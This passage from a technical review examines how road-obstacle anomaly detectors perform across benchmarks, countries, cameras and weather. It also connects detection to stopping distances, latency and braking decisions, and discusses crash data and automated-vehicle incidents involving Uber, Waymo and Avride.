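RbA, which flags pixels not covered by any known-class mask, has the opposite problem to PEBAL. Its FPR95 is 0.08 percent on RoadObstacle21 but 22.6 percent on LostAndFound-NoKnown. Domain shift can't explain this, because LostAndFound closely resembles Cityscapes, while Nayal and colleagues describe RoadObstacle21 as very different from it. The average obstacle is also about the same size in both sets, at 0.08 percent of the image in LostAndFound and 0.10 percent in RoadObstacle21.

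RbA's component F1 is 2 points higher on LostAndFound-NoKnown. It evidently detects most obstacles about as well as before, but gives a minority of obstacle pixels scores as low as those of ordinary surroundings, which is enough to give it a poor FPR95.

The most likely cause is that a known-class mask covers the obstacle, as when Mask2Former labels a toy car as a car. The many near-identical frames in LostAndFound could make this worse, because an object that RbA consistently misses counts as many misses.

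### Indian roads

*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar and colleagues, 2025) introduced ISSU, a benchmark for testing detectors in a different country. Most of its still images come from *IDD* (2018), a dataset of Indian roads where traffic and surroundings vary more in appearance than in earlier datasets.

Annotators found the anomalies in ISSU, none of which were placed or pasted in, by searching existing images for objects within 2 metres of the road that could damage a vehicle or force it to change course. Images with such objects went into a test set of 980 still images, and 3,436 images without them became the training set. A second test set has 1,138 labelled frames from 103 video clips, recorded with different cameras.

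The benchmark compares detectors trained on the Indian images with versions trained on Cityscapes. The next table gives results for the still images, scored only on the road and the anomalies. Delić and colleagues list these results alongside their own for SAFe.

| Detector | Trained on Indian images: AP | FPR95 | Trained on Cityscapes: AP | FPR95 | Change in AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | 95.8 | 1.5% | 93.8 | 1.7% | −2.0 |
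| PixOOD | 93.1 | 4.3% | 92.3 | 5.1% | −0.8 |
| PEBAL | 92.5 | 1.9% | 73.6 | 40.8% | −18.9 |
| RbA | 95.8 | 1.7% | 76.1 | 68.9% | −19.7 |
| UNO | 94.0 | 1.2% | 66.3 | 90.8% | −27.7 |
| EAM | 95.6 | 1.6% | 61.4 | 93.4% | −34.2 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 48.9 | 78.5% | 63.3 | 45.8% | +14.4 |

SAFe and PixOOD, which use frozen features from DINO models, lose almost nothing. The other five methods use Mask2Former, including PEBAL, which the researchers adapted to it for this test. Four of these five lose between 19 and 34 points. Mask2Anomaly improves, but its initial result was so poor that its training on the Indian images may have gone badly.

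Some older detectors also perform better when the country changes. When trained on Cityscapes, DaCUP reaches an AP of 86.0 and JSRNet 80.7, both higher than any Mask2Former detector. On RoadObstacle21 the order reverses, with the Mask2Former detector RbA scoring well above DaCUP and far above JSRNet.

Laskar and colleagues say that changing country matters less when detectors are scored only on the road, because roads look much alike everywhere. This fits the results for SAFe and PixOOD but not for the Mask2Former detectors, whose false positive rates rise enormously. The paper's curves suggest why. With Cityscapes training, RbA and UNO catch 80 percent of anomalous pixels at a false positive rate of 15 percent or less, but lowering the threshold further finds almost no more until it produces a very large number of false positives. Example images for RbA show anomalies that it misses partly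 or completely at that point. The same pattern probably explains RbA's result on LostAndFound-NoKnown.

A developer who checked only the segmentation of known classes might not notice the problem, because UNO's mIoU on those classes falls only from 73.7 to 68.1 percent when the training data changes from Indian images to Cityscapes.

The advantage of frozen features largely disappears when the whole scene is evaluated. In this evaluation of the still images, SAFe's AP falls from 58.8 with Indian training data to 32.1 with Cityscapes, and PixOOD's falls from 20.3 to 11.4. RbA's AP also falls, from 79.1 to 56.4, but is higher than the other two with either training set. However, its FPR95 with Cityscapes training is 81 percent, compared with 17 percent for SAFe.

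Object size accounts for some of these differences. In a separate analysis by size, PixOOD had an F1 of 22 on the smallest anomalies and 20 on the largest, while RbA trained on stand-ins had 12 and 70. PixOOD evaluates small patches, and a patch from the middle of a large object may look like part of a building or an ordinary vehicle. This may also be why PixOOD does badly on RoadAnomaly21, where the average anomaly covers 4 percent of the image.

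#### A change of camera

The video frames are harder than the still images, even for detectors trained on Indian images. On obstacles, RbA's AP falls from 95.8 on the still images to 57.2 on the video frames. UNO's AP falls from 94.0 to 56.1, and its FPR95 rises from 1 to 92 percent. PixOOD's AP falls by 10 points and SAFe's by 8.

RbA's performance therefore drops twice as much when moving to the video frames as when moving the training data from India to Europe. The camera is probably not the only cause. The video frames show obstacles at a range of distances, and 24 percent of the frames have poor light, compared with 13 percent of the still images. Still, a carmaker that replaces a camera would have good reason to test its detector again, even if the cars stay in the same country.

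### Rain, snow and sandstorms

ComsAmy, a benchmark that Xia and colleagues introduced, tests detectors in both clear and bad weather. Its 468 photographs from the web show 48 types of anomaly in places such as cities, forests, deserts and polar regions. Of these, 250 were taken in clear weather and 218 at night or in rain, frost, fog, blizzards or sandstorms. An object counts as an anomaly only if it is outside the Cityscapes classes, could get in the car's way and is big or heavy enough to matter in a collision.

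| Detector | Clear: AP | FPR95 | Adverse: AP | FPR95 | Loss of AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 32.9 | 68.3% | 19.3 | 83.1% | 13.6 |
| PEBAL | 40.4 | 55.4% | 21.3 | 84.2% | 19.1 |
| RPL | 65.4 | 43.6% | 49.7 | 61.4% | 15.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly with DiffEEL | 72.9 | 31.5% | 52.3 | 54.1% | 20.5 |

DiffEEL, the paper's own training method, adds computer-generated objects to the stand-ins and combines energy with entropy in the score. It improves the overall results, raising RPL's AP on all 468 images from 59.4 to 66.1, but weather still affects detectors trained with it. The one in the table loses more AP than the other detectors there.

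Xia and colleagues report that RPL and Mask2Anomaly hold up fairly well at night and in frost or fog, and do worst in sandstorms, blizzards and rain. This order is uncertain because the six conditions share only 218 images, about 36 each on average. The weather plausibly caused the drop in performance, but the clear and adverse images also show different places and objects, so harder objects or unusual backgrounds may have contributed.

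ComsAmy also shows how well detectors handle new images. Anomalies cover 13 percent of ComsAmy and 14 percent of RoadAnomaly21, so AP is roughly comparable between the two. The softmax score does slightly better on ComsAmy's clear images than on RoadAnomaly21 (32.9 against 28.0). PEBAL does worse (40.4 against 49.1), as does RPL (65.4 against 83.5), although the 83.5 comes from a version with additional training. These newer detectors may have become too closely fitted to RoadAnomaly21, but ComsAmy's wider range of anomalies could also explain the drop.

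#### Generated weather

Besides training images, ClimaOoD has a test set of 1,200 generated images covering 93 types of anomaly. Liu and colleagues tested four detectors on it without retraining them. The table shows the AP for two of the six kinds of place and the average loss over all six.

| Detector | City street, clear | Adverse | Tunnel, clear | Adverse | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
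| UNO | 74.8 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 69.0 | 1.3 |
| RPL | 74.0 | 72.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 | 1.5 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 60.0 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 1.3 |
| RbA | 50.0 | 48.0 | 40.0 | 38.0 | 1.8 |

The losses range from 0.7 to 2 points, about a tenth of those on ComsAmy. The paper's text describes losses of 3 to 5 points in tunnels and at night, but its table shows no more than 2 points in tunnels and has no separate results for night. The kind of place affected performance far more than the weather did. RPL's AP in clear weather ranged from 69.5 in tunnels to 87.2 in car parks.

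The small effect of weather may come from how the test set was made. Real rain can hide objects, blur the lens and add camera noise, but an image generator can add rain to a street scene without any of these effects. Liu and colleagues also hand-picked the test images, favouring those with clear labels, which may have removed images where the object was hard to see. ComsAmy's real photographs are therefore better evidence of how much bad weather reduces performance, even though the comparison is less controlled.

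RbA ranks last on ClimaOoD, with an overall AP of 51.0 compared with 80.5 for UNO and 77.3 for RPL, but it ranks ahead of both on the RoadObstacle21 test images.

### Are the older benchmarks saturated?

Shoeb and colleagues write that the available benchmark datasets "have saturated" and call for new ones with moving and partly hidden objects, several kinds of sensors and more complex streets. The next table lists the best result for each measure, and these often come from different detectors. The ISSU results are for obstacles and come from detectors trained on Indian images.

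| Test set | Best AP | Best FPR95 | Best component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | 95.5 | 0.04% | 78.4 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 96.3 | 2.0% | 60.9 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 85.1 | 1.5% | 72.6 |
| ISSU, still images | 95.8 | 1.2% | 41.5 |
| ISSU, video frames | 87.4 | 4.4% | 31.1 |

The pixel measures are nearly saturated on RoadObstacle21 and, to a lesser degree, RoadAnomaly21, but component F1 is well below 100 everywhere. Separating individual objects is harder still. On the OoDIS labels, SAFe's AP over objects is the best, at only 41.7 on RoadObstacle21 and 17.7 on RoadAnomaly21.

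The age of the datasets does not fully explain the problem. In the paper that introduced ISSU, AP on still images was already 95.8, while component F1 was 41.5. Pixel measures on the road can evidently approach their ceiling quickly when the training and test images are similar, even if many separate objects are badly outlined or missed.

When AP is near its maximum, it is also weak evidence of which detector is better. On RoadObstacle21, UEM's AP is 1 point higher than UNO's, but its component F1 is 34 points lower. The largest obstacle in that test set makes up almost a tenth of all obstacle pixels. The scores a detector gives that one object could change its AP by more than the 2.6-point range across SAFe, RbA, UEM, FlowCLAS, UNO and EAM.

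A detector with a very low FPR95 can still miss many obstacles. The metric allows it to miss 5 percent of the obstacle pixels, or about 40,000 pixels across RoadObstacle21. If 100 of the 388 obstacles covered 400 pixels each, the detector could miss all 100 completely.

The number of object types limits the conclusions further. RoadObstacle21 has 31 types. Suppose they were a random sample of everything that ends up on roads, and a detector found all of them. If the detector would miss a share p of all types in the world, its chance of missing none in the sample is

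(1 − p)³¹

A perfect result on RoadObstacle21 would still be compatible with missing about 9 percent of object types, or one in eleven, because a detector with that miss rate would have about a 5 percent chance of achieving it. For the seven types in LostAndFound-NoKnown, the same calculation gives 35 percent, or about one in three. Adding more pictures of the same objects would not reduce these figures.

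The real uncertainty is larger because staged objects aren't a random sample of road obstacles. They are more likely to be boxes or toys than a loose lorry wheel or a sheet of metal sliding across a motorway.

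## From an anomaly map to braking in time

Benchmark scores show how well a detector finds obstacles, but not whether it finds them early enough for a car to stop. The deadline is the stopping distance, which depends on the speed v, the total delay t before the brakes take hold, and the deceleration a:

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

With a delay of 1 second and firm braking at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 100 km/h covers 28 metres before it starts to slow and another 64 while braking, or 92 metres in total. It needs 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

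The distance also determines how large the obstacle appears in the image. An object of width W at distance d appears f·W/d pixels wide to a camera with a focal length of f pixels. The focal length of the Cityscapes camera is about 2,260 pixels. The table shows how large a crate 30 centimetres wide and high would appear in such a camera's image at the last moment when the car can still stop in time.

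| Speed | Stopping distance | Width of crate | Area of crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 14 m | 48 pixels | about 2,300 pixels |
| 50 km/h | 30 m | 23 pixels | about 510 pixels |
| 80 km/h | 63 m | 11 pixels | about 114 pixels |
| 100 km/h | 92 m | 7 pixels | about 54 pixels |
| 130 km/h | 145 m | 5 pixels | about 22 pixels |

At the stopping distance for 100 km/h, the crate is barely large enough to pass the benchmark's filter, which deletes regions smaller than 50 pixels. If the detector's mask misses one column of the crate's pixels, about 47 remain, and the filter deletes the crate. The comparison is rough because the benchmark images come from other cameras. On a wet road, if the tyres allow only 4 m/s² of braking, the car needs 124 metres to stop, and at that distance the crate covers only 30 pixels.

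Most test images are easier than this. The average obstacle in LostAndFound, which uses the Cityscapes camera setup, covers about 1,700 pixels, as many as the crate would at 16 metres. A car can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 33 km/h or less. The published distance results for DenseHybrid, which performed well far from the camera, end at 50 metres, enough for a car to stop from about 69 km/h.

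### What a tenth of a second costs

Each extra 100 milliseconds of delay adds 2.8 metres to the stopping distance at 100 km/h and 1.4 metres at 50 km/h. That sounds harmless, but a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. If it starts braking 2.8 metres too late, it reaches the crate at

√(2 · 6 · 2.8) = 5.8 m/s

or 21 km/h. If it starts half a second too late, it hits the crate at 46 km/h.

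Some of the most accurate detectors are far too slow for a car to brake in time. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation, and in that time a car at 100 km/h travels 214 metres.

In July 2026, de Martino and colleagues published a much faster version of PixOOD, the detector that compares DINOv2 patch features with stored examples of each known class. They made three changes:

- They replaced the large DINOv2 backbone with a small one.
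- They moved the final statistical test from the main processor to the graphics chip. The original code copied data between the two for every image and worked through the 19 classes one at a time. Since the test needs only two numbers per class, the new code looks up its result in a precomputed grid of 200 by 200 values and interpolates between the nearest four.
- They compiled the detector for the specific chip with NVIDIA's TensorRT software and used half the usual numerical precision.

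The table gives running times on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles, with the longer side of each image reduced to 640 pixels. These times exclude loading and normalising the image.

| Version | Time per image | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Small backbone, original scoring | 235 ms | 4.3 |
| Scoring on the graphics chip | 62 ms | 16 |
| Compiled, half precision | 13 ms | 75 |

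The speed-up shortens the stopping distance at 100 km/h by about 6 metres and easily meets the researchers' target of 25 images per second. It seems to have little effect on accuracy. The new scoring code changed AP by less than 0.15 percent, and on the road area of LostAndFound, the version with the small backbone had an AP of 87.5, in line with published results for the large backbone.

However, de Martino and colleagues measured this accuracy on images 2,048 pixels wide and the headline speed on images reduced to 640. In the smaller images, the crate at 92 metres is 2.3 pixels wide, while a DINOv2 patch is 14. The crate doesn't fill a patch until it is 15 metres away, which is the stopping distance from about 31 km/h. Processing time doubled to 28 milliseconds at 896 pixels. A full-size LostAndFound image has at least four times as many patches as an 896-pixel image, so it would probably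 take more than 100 milliseconds.

There are no LostAndFound accuracy results for the small images. The nearest evidence is from OSDaR-AR, a set of 1,800 railway images with virtual obstacles on and around the tracks. The table shows the effect of image size on that dataset.

| Longer side of image | DINOv2 AP | FPR95 | DINOv3 AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,792 pixels | 43.6 | 30% | 56.8 | 30% |
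| 896 pixels | 46.8 | 32% | 24.9 | 46% |
| 640 pixels | 39.5 | 37% | 10.6 | 56% |

DINOv2 loses little in the smaller images, but DINOv3, which has slightly larger patches, becomes almost useless.

On the railway images, which are scored in full, even the best version flags 30 percent of the normal pixels when it catches 95 percent of the obstacle pixels. Scoring the full frame of LostAndFound had a similar effect. The railway labels mark only the virtual obstacles, so real oddities count as false alarms, but they can't account for 30 percent of the normal pixels. The fast detector therefore still needs another system to identify the road before its alarms can be allowed to trigger the brakes.

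### From flagged pixels to a manoeuvre

Suppose the detector gives the distant crate a high score. The car's software still has to turn those 54 pixels into a decision, for example in these steps:

1. **Threshold.** The distant crate has few pixels to spare, so a slightly high threshold may lose it completely.
2. **Grouping.** The software joins neighbouring pixels into regions and discards those that are too small or outside the car's path. A fixed size limit works badly here, because 50 pixels correspond to an object 29 centimetres across at 92 metres but only 9 centimetres across at 30 metres. The limit should therefore be lower for regions near the horizon.
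3. **Confirmation.** Waiting for two more frames, at ten per second, removes some flickering false alarms but costs 5.6 metres at 100 km/h.
4. **Distance.** On a flat road, the distance is f·h/y, where h is the height of the camera and y is the number of pixel rows between the horizon and the bottom of the region. For a camera 1.2 metres up, the crate at 92 metres is 29 rows below the horizon. If the car tilts by a tenth of a degree, the image shifts by 4 rows, and the estimate becomes 81 or 106 metres.
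5. **Manoeuvre.** The car brakes, steers around the object or drives over it.

LiDAR measures distance directly and avoids the error from tilting. But the beams of the 128-beam sensor described earlier are more than half a metre apart at 92 metres, so they may all miss the crate.

Steering can need less room than braking at higher speeds. Moving a car 2 metres sideways with a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² takes about 1.6 seconds. With the same 1-second delay, this requires 73 metres at 100 km/h, compared with 92 for stopping. At 50 km/h, steering requires 37 metres and stopping requires 30. Steering only helps if the space beside the obstacle is free and stays free.

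Driving over an object is safe only if it is low and harmless, which is hard to judge from far away. At 92 metres, a board 5 centimetres high fills about one row of pixels, and a box 15 centimetres high fills fewer than four. The car can slow down while it collects more evidence. From 80 km/h it needs only 63 metres to stop, and at that distance an object covers twice as many pixels as at 92 metres.

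### How many crashes debris and animals cause

US crash databases don't record debris as a separate cause, so researchers have to estimate its toll. For *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025), the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety read 901 police reports from Michigan to find out how often crashes that looked debris-related actually were. It then applied those proportions to federal crash data for 2018 to 2023 and estimated about 53,000 police-reported crashes, 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 55 to 89 for the deaths.

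Vehicle parts, mostly tyres, were involved in 29 percent of the debris crashes, and lost cargo such as sofas and mattresses in 19 percent. In another 21 percent, the police report did not identify the object. The estimate includes dead animals on the road but not live ones.

Collisions with live animals kill more people. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), an analysis of federal records by a US insurers' research institute, lists 210 deaths in 2024 and 234 in 2023 in crashes that began with hitting an animal. In an older review of 147 such crashes, 77 percent of the animals were deer. Non-fatal collisions are far more common. The Independent's *1.7 million animals were killed by cars on America’s roads last year* (2026) reports 1.7 million insurance claims in twelve months, but that count comes from a law firm, not a government agency, and the headline counts every claim as a dead animal.

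Both causes are a small part of the total. *Summary of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reports 6.1 million police-reported crashes and 40,901 deaths for 2023. Debris accounts for a little under 1 percent of crashes and about 0.2 percent of deaths, and animals for about 0.6 percent of deaths. These figures describe human drivers, who can usually recognise an unexpected object such as a sofa, so they are weak evidence of how often an automated car would hit one.

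### Missing an obstacle or braking for nothing

Avoiding an obstacle can be more dangerous than hitting it. Crashes in which a driver had tried to avoid debris made up 11 percent of the AAA Foundation's debris crashes, but accounted for 25 percent of the injuries and 49 percent of the deaths. Most of these drivers had swerved. Drivers who swerve successfully don't appear in crash reports, so the figures don't show that swerving is usually the wrong choice. They are still a good reason to prevent an automated car from swerving when it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle.

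Needless braking mainly endangers the people behind. Whether to brake depends on the harm of a collision, C_hit, the harm of braking for nothing, C_false, and the probability p that the obstacle is real. Braking does more good than harm if

p > C_false / (C_false + C_hit)

If a collision is 100 times as harmful as a needless emergency stop, the car should brake hard once p exceeds about 1 percent. In the earlier example of a detector on mostly clear roads, fewer than one alarm in a thousand was genuine. That is well below the threshold, so the car shouldn't brake hard for a single alarm from that detector. At ten frames per second, with a false alarm in one frame out of a hundred, the detector would raise about 360 false alarms per hour.

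Easing off the accelerator does much less harm than an emergency stop, so a much lower probability of an obstacle can justify it. A car could respond to a weak alarm by slowing gently and reserve hard braking for obstacles confirmed in later frames.

Crash reports from automated vehicles offer limited evidence on the risk of being hit from behind. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed 1,437 crashes of cars and other light vehicles reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. In 97 percent of the 446 rear-end crashes, the other vehicle ran into the automated one.

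Sudden braking doesn't seem to explain most of these crashes. Of the driverless cars hit from behind, 78 percent were standing still and only 9 percent were slowing down. The share slowing down was 17 percent for cars with a safety driver and the automation switched on. The analysis doesn't show how often the braking was unnecessary. It also mostly covers city driving, with an average speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h), so it provides little evidence about emergency stops on motorways.

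### Why a dog is not a tyre

A score map may give a dog and a lost tyre the same value, although the car should respond to them differently. A tyre lying in the lane will usually still be there when the car arrives, so the software can plan a path around it or stop in front of it using only its position and size.

A dog may move before the car can stop. A car at 50 km/h takes 3.3 seconds to stop, including the 1-second delay. A dog trotting at 2 m/s covers 6.6 metres in that time, nearly the width of two lanes. If the car steers towards the space beside the dog, the dog may be there when the car arrives. Slowing down early is better because it leaves more time whichever way the dog goes.

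The right response also depends on the animal's size. Hitting a deer can injure the people in the car, which justifies hard braking, but swerving may cause a worse collision. IIHS reports that in 37 percent of the animal-related deaths in 2024, the most harmful event was something other than hitting the animal, such as a rollover or a collision with another vehicle. A small animal poses little danger to the people in the car, but driving over it may kill it, which isn't a concern with a cardboard box of the same size.

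Anomaly segmentation alone cannot make these distinctions. Shoeb and colleagues observe that little research examines how its output affects a car's planning or how to predict the behaviour of unknown objects. A cautious planner could treat every unknown object as able to move until several frames suggest otherwise. A test car in Arizona instead treated unknown objects as static.

### The Uber crash of 2018

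On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software did. The car had LiDAR, radar and cameras. Its software classified detected objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", which meant unknown.

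| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
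| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | began a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert |

The software had therefore detected the woman early but misclassified her. Each time her label changed, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also assumed that any object labelled "other" would stay still. A correct "unknown" label would not have helped, because the software treated unknown objects as harmless unless they were already in the car's path.

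The car was travelling at about 71 km/h. With the 1-second delay and 6 m/s² braking used above, it would have needed roughly 53 metres to stop. It was that far from the point of impact about 2.7 seconds before the collision, and the first detection came almost 3 seconds before that.

Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second pause in braking because it feared false alarms would cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres. During the pause, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the safety driver took over, but it gave her no alert. She had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The system was also designed not to brake at full strength if braking could no longer prevent the collision, although full braking would have reduced the speed of impact.

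Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

People and bicycles are both known classes, so this was not a failure to recognise an anomaly in the benchmarks' sense. But a car with a perfect anomaly map could fail in the same way if its planner assumed that unknown objects never move, or if its developers delayed braking because of frequent false alarms.

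### Gates, chains and other fixed objects

In May 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven such collisions that NHTSA had raised and nine more that the company disclosed, all between December 2022 and December 2024. Nobody was injured. Waymo had already updated the whole fleet by the end of 2024, so the recall required no further repair.

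The filing attributes the collisions to how the software detected or responded to the object, but doesn't specify which applied in each case. The cars may have missed some barriers, misjudged others and detected a few without stopping. A chain 1 centimetre thick is hard to see because it would be about 2 pixels high at 10 metres in a Cityscapes-type image, and less than one pixel high at 30 metres. But a closed gate is large, so size in the image can't explain every case.

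Automated cars from Avride, a smaller company that tests in Texas, have also hit stationary objects. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the regulator began in May 2026 to investigate 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. In some of them, the car hit a stationary object that partly blocked the lane. Avride recalled the software of 223 vehicles that August, but the recall summary describes unsafe lane changes and merging near other vehicles, so it doesn't explain the collisions with objects.

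In Wiacek's analysis, 111 of the 1,437 crashes involved an automated vehicle driving into a stationary or other object. That category groups lost cargo with gates and poles, so it can't be used to estimate how often automated cars hit unexpected debris.

### Ducks, cats and dogs

Companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, including some collisions with animals. The reports are short, and NHTSA warns that they may be incomplete or unverified. Few of the reports on animal collisions include whether the car detected the animal.

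Waymo's *Report 30270-15403* (2026) describes a collision in San Francisco in June 2026, when a dog ran out between two parked cars. The robotaxi began to slow and steer left, but the dog kept crossing and ran into its front right side, at a reported speed of 16 mph (26 km/h). The car evidently detected something in time to react but too late to avoid contact. A better anomaly score could hardly have helped while the parked cars hid the dog, but driving past them more slowly would have.

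Avride's *Report 31101-14654* (2026) describes a March 2026 collision in Austin, in which one of its cars approached a duck lying in the road, drove straight ahead at 15 mph (24 km/h) and killed it. A resident quoted in *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) said the car didn't slow down at all. Avride said it was investigating.

At that speed a car needs only about 10 metres to stop. At that distance, an object 30 centimetres wide would span 65 pixels in a Cityscapes-type image, so the duck was probably large enough to detect. Neither account says whether the software missed it, mistook it for something harmless, or detected it and drove on, each of which would need a different fix.

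In October 2025, a cat sat down partly under the front of a Waymo car that had stopped to pick up passengers in San Francisco. A pedestrian reached for the cat, which moved farther under the car. The car then drove off, and its rear tyre hit the cat, which died. Waymo's *Report 30270-12070* (2025) doesn't say whether the car had detected the cat at any point. A forward-facing camera can't see under the car, so the software would have needed a record that the cat had gone there and not come out, which a detector that scores each image separately doesn't keep.

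Waymo's *Report 30270-13270* (2025), on a collision at 20 mph (32 km/h) in November 2025, is the least informative of these reports. It states only that the car hit and injured a domestic animal in its lane. It doesn't mention braking, steering or where the animal came from.

### Use in production vehicles

It is not publicly known whether any production car or commercial robotaxi uses anomaly segmentation, because companies disclose little about their perception software. Waymo's recall filing, for instance, identifies the faulty component only as its fifth-generation driving software. More is known about Uber's system because the NTSB published a detailed account of it. Uber's test car in 2018 already had an "other" label for unknown objects, but the system assigned labels to objects it had detected with several sensors, and the NTSB's account doesn't describe a score for every pixel.

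The car industry takes part in the research. Daimler helped create LostAndFound, and two of the three researchers behind the survey by Shoeb and colleagues work for Continental, a major car parts supplier. Shoeb and colleagues describe real-time use on a vehicle's own computer as a problem for future work and call for smaller models that can share computation with the car's other vision tasks. De Martino and colleagues knew of no earlier study that systematically measured the speed and energy use of anomaly segmentation on embedded automotive or railway hardware. Carmakers may have measured these privately, but outsiders cannot compare those results with the published benchmarks.
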